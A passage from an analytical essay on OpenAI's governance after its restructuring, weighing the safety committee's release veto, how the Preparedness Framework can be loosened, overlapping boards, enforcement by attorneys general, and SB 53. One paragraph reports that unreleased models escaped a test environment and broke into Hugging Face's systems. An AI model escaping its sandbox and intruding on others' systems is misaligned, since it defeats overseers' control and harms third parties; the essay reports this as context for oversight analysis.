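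OpenAI can't end the California agreement on its own, because ending it requires both parties' written consent. But the agreement doesn't protect the public if an attorney general agrees to end it.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. The example company's article 12 lacks this useful feature. If OpenAI raised a threshold, the committee could still block the release, because its power doesn't depend on the wording of the safety policy.

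The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. These delays weaken a criticism in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), where Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called nonprofit control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter also said nobody had pushed back, so his testimony doesn't show what the committee would do if the company resisted.

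The committee's powers have weaker legal protection than Class N does. They rest on two documents:

- A written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on 15 September 2024. This is a kind of board resolution, so the Foundation's board can presumably change it. OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company, which gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The two parties can amend it, and need only send the Attorney General any material amendment promptly.

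One sentence of the California agreement commits OpenAI more firmly, by providing that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. But the next sentence requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which implies that this authority can be changed. The Attorney General could argue that the Foundation may change the committee's other powers but not this one, while the Foundation could argue that it may change any of them after giving notice.

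Bracy describes the charter differently, saying that the Class N share itself carries sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase the charter doesn't define. If Bracy is right, the company can't remove this authority without the Foundation's approval, but the Foundation's board could still decide how much of it to give the committee.

The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described that practice as oversight of major releases, with authority to delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were resolved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the right also covers other decisions, such as training a model or rewriting the safety policy.

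A veto over releases would have come too late to prevent an incident in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The committee also has authority over model development, so it could have demanded better safeguards if it had known of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them.

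### Who approves changes to the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's safety policy is the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 edition, OpenAI changes it in three steps:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff inside the company, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation.
2. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides.
3. The board may reverse the decision.

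OpenAI's arrangement is weaker than the example company's original clause 9, which required four directors to vote twice. At OpenAI one person can loosen the policy in a single step, and the change stands unless the board acts. The advisory group can't delay the change, because the chief executive can decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms.

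The framework gives the safety committee "visibility" and lets it review decisions, but doesn't require its consent. The contract might require it. Rewriting a safety policy is naturally described as an action "relating to safety and security", and if the contract is read that way, the committee can veto a looser framework. But the contract could also be read as covering only particular models, not general rules. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract.

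The April 2025 edition loosened OpenAI's policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The new edition dropped that risk scale. It also let OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, much like the exception that the four directors added to clause 4. If OpenAI does this, it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

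OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. In August 2026 it said its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain's September report found that OpenAI had by then rated Astra as Critical while the framework's April 2025 edition was still in force. That edition predates the restructuring, so it refers to "the Board" as if OpenAI had only one. The new edition should specify which board can reverse the chief executive's decisions and whether the committee must consent to changes.

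### The same people on both boards

In October 2026 nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September. Both serve on the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

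This overlap weakens every rule that requires the Foundation's approval. If the nine shared directors vote as the company's board to weaken Class N, they can then approve the amendment as the Foundation's board, where six votes are a majority. Kolter and Christiano can't block it unless four of the nine change their votes.

The nine do have different duties at the second meeting. As Foundation directors, they must serve the mission, and an attorney general can sue them if they don't. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and shared directors should at least know the business well. The agreement also requires annual training on their separate duties. But Taylor, testifying in the Musk trial, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A director who sees the roles that way may not think of the Foundation's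 approval as a separate decision.

The agreement bars the committee's chair from the company's board, and required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who isn't on that board. It doesn't fix the committee's size or how its other members join and leave. A Foundation board that wanted a more agreeable committee could try enlarging it and adding supporters, as South Africa's government did with its Senate.

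### Who can go to court

Even a well-drafted veto needs someone who can enforce it. Four kinds of people or bodies might sue over a broken consent rule.

- **An attorney general** can sue a charity's directors for misusing their powers. In Delaware the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorneys general mainly regulate nonprofits rather than public benefit corporations, so a company without a nonprofit above it usually lacks this enforcer. The example company has a partial substitute, because a nonprofit holds its Class C share.
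- **The holder of the special share**, such as a trust or the Foundation, can sue if the company breaks the terms of that share. Its own board or trustees decide whether to do so, and at OpenAI most of them would be suing over a decision they had made themselves.
- **A shareholder** can sue over some breaches of the directors' duties. Under the December 2024 plan, nobody else could have challenged the company for neglecting its mission. Shareholders may prefer the looser policy, as they may at the example company.
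- **A committee** is in the weakest position. OpenAI's committee is part of the Foundation and isn't a party to the contract that gives it its approval right, so the Foundation would probably have to bring the claim. Ben & Jerry's independent directors met a similar obstacle when a judge dismissed most of their case.

Members of the public can campaign and complain, but they usually depend on an attorney general to act. Private lawsuits can still help them by forcing the release of information. For example, the best public evidence of how OpenAI's committee works came from testimony in Musk's case.

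A court can stop a change before it takes effect only if someone learns of it in time, as the plaintiffs did in New South Wales. California's 21-day notice period provides that time for changes to Class N. The notice must contain all the material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so a vague letter from OpenAI wouldn't start the 21 days. If a dispute follows, the San Francisco Superior Court decides it. The agreement sets no notice period for loosening the Preparedness Framework, so that change could take effect the day it is adopted.

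The Foundation pays for the Attorney General's review of these notices, including the cost of outside experts. The clause covers reviewing and evaluating a proposal but has no provision for a lawsuit, which the state would presumably have to fund.

The committee's own resources have better protection. The company must supply the Foundation with staff, technology and services free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the company can't end the arrangement alone. Ben & Jerry's foundation had no such guarantee. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company.

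An enforcer can also agree to a change. If the Foundation approves an amendment in writing, the company has complied with its charter, and only the attorneys general can object. In California's agreement, the Attorney General "waives none" of his rights, which should make it harder for OpenAI to treat his silence as acceptance. He could still sign a new agreement with weaker terms. Having two attorneys general helps, because California's consent wouldn't release OpenAI from its commitments to Delaware. But both offices are elected, and a future attorney general may have other priorities.

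California's Attorney General approved OpenAI's restructuring with a promise that safety would have priority, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In 2026 his office confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, and in September it announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

### Notice compared with a veto

A veto blocks a change until the consenting body agrees, while a duty to give notice lets the change go ahead unless someone stops it. The difference is large when the people who hold the right are busy, divided or short of money.

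Suppose the example company's trust had a right to 21 days' notice before the board loosened clause 4, but no veto. To stop the change, the trustees would have to read the proposal, hire a lawyer, find a legal ground for objecting and persuade a judge, all within three weeks. If the board had the power to make the change, there might be no legal ground, and the notice would only inform the trustees of it. With a veto, they could block the change by declining to sign.

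Notice is more useful to a body that has some other power, such as the attorneys general, who can sue over the Foundation directors' duty to the mission, or Anthropic's trust, which can replace directors. Notice also has an advantage over a veto because nobody can use it to block a good change forever. Article 12 therefore uses both notice and a veto.

### California's publication law

Publication laws notify everyone, but often after the change. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a changed safety framework and their reasons for changing it, but it doesn't require anyone's consent.

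OpenAI published a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Under it, OpenAI's legal department manages updates. Material updates go to the Foundation's safety committee "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. The public may therefore not learn that a rule was loosened until a month after the change took effect.

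Another weakness is that OpenAI has two documents, and the one it can be penalized for breaking under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, contains fewer promises than the other, the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain notes that the Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and that it mostly covers models OpenAI releases rather than ones it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law, which is a fair reason for the legal document to be shorter. But OpenAI could then argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to publish or explain the removal of a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

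After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Neither measure would require a company to get anyone's consent before loosening its safety policy, though an auditor might notice the change sooner.

### The planned stock listing

Bracy reports that OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to sell its shares to the public. A company usually rewrites its charter before a listing, as Anthropic did. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not amended its charter since the restructuring, so the listing is likely to be the first serious test of the Foundation's approval rights.

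If the new charter reduces the rights of Class N, the Foundation must approve it and California must get 21 days' notice. If the listing only adds ordinary shares with no vote in electing directors, it may need neither approval nor notice. It could still dilute the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. The committee's approval right is in a contract separate from the charter, so investors and the attorneys general should ask for written confirmation that the contract will continue.

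The table applies the same steps to OpenAI as to Anthropic and adds a step on enforcement. "Unknown" means the answer depends on a document OpenAI hasn't published.

| Step | OpenAI's provision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require the Foundation's consent to a looser policy | The chief executive decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The committee's contract may require its approval. | Fails under the framework, unknown under the contract |
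| Make that rule protect itself | The Foundation and the company can amend the contract together | Holds against the company alone, fails if both boards agree |
| Put the Foundation's powers where the company's board can't change them alone | The charter requires the Foundation's approval for changes that harm Class N | Holds |
| Block conversion or surrender of the Foundation's shares | Only the Foundation's board can give up Class N | Holds against the company. The Foundation can surrender them, perhaps without notice to California. |
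| Block a merger or a move to another state | The Foundation must approve a sale of the company, and any merger that harms Class N | Holds for those mergers. A move depends on the words "or otherwise". |
| Block the transfer of a model to a company with no policy | The committee oversees "controlled affiliates", and the Foundation must approve sales of material assets | Holds for subsidiaries, unknown for a licence to an outsider |
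| Stop the company's board from choosing who consents | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards | Fails, except that the committee's chair can't be a company director |
| Let the Foundation choose the company's directors freely | It has the sole power to appoint them | Holds |
| Make the override hard to use | Two-thirds of shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year but can't replace them | Holds while the Foundation keeps its ordinary shares |
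| Give an outsider the right to enforce the rules | Two attorneys general can sue, and California gets 21 days' notice of some changes | Holds for changes to Class N. A looser safety policy requires no advance notice. |
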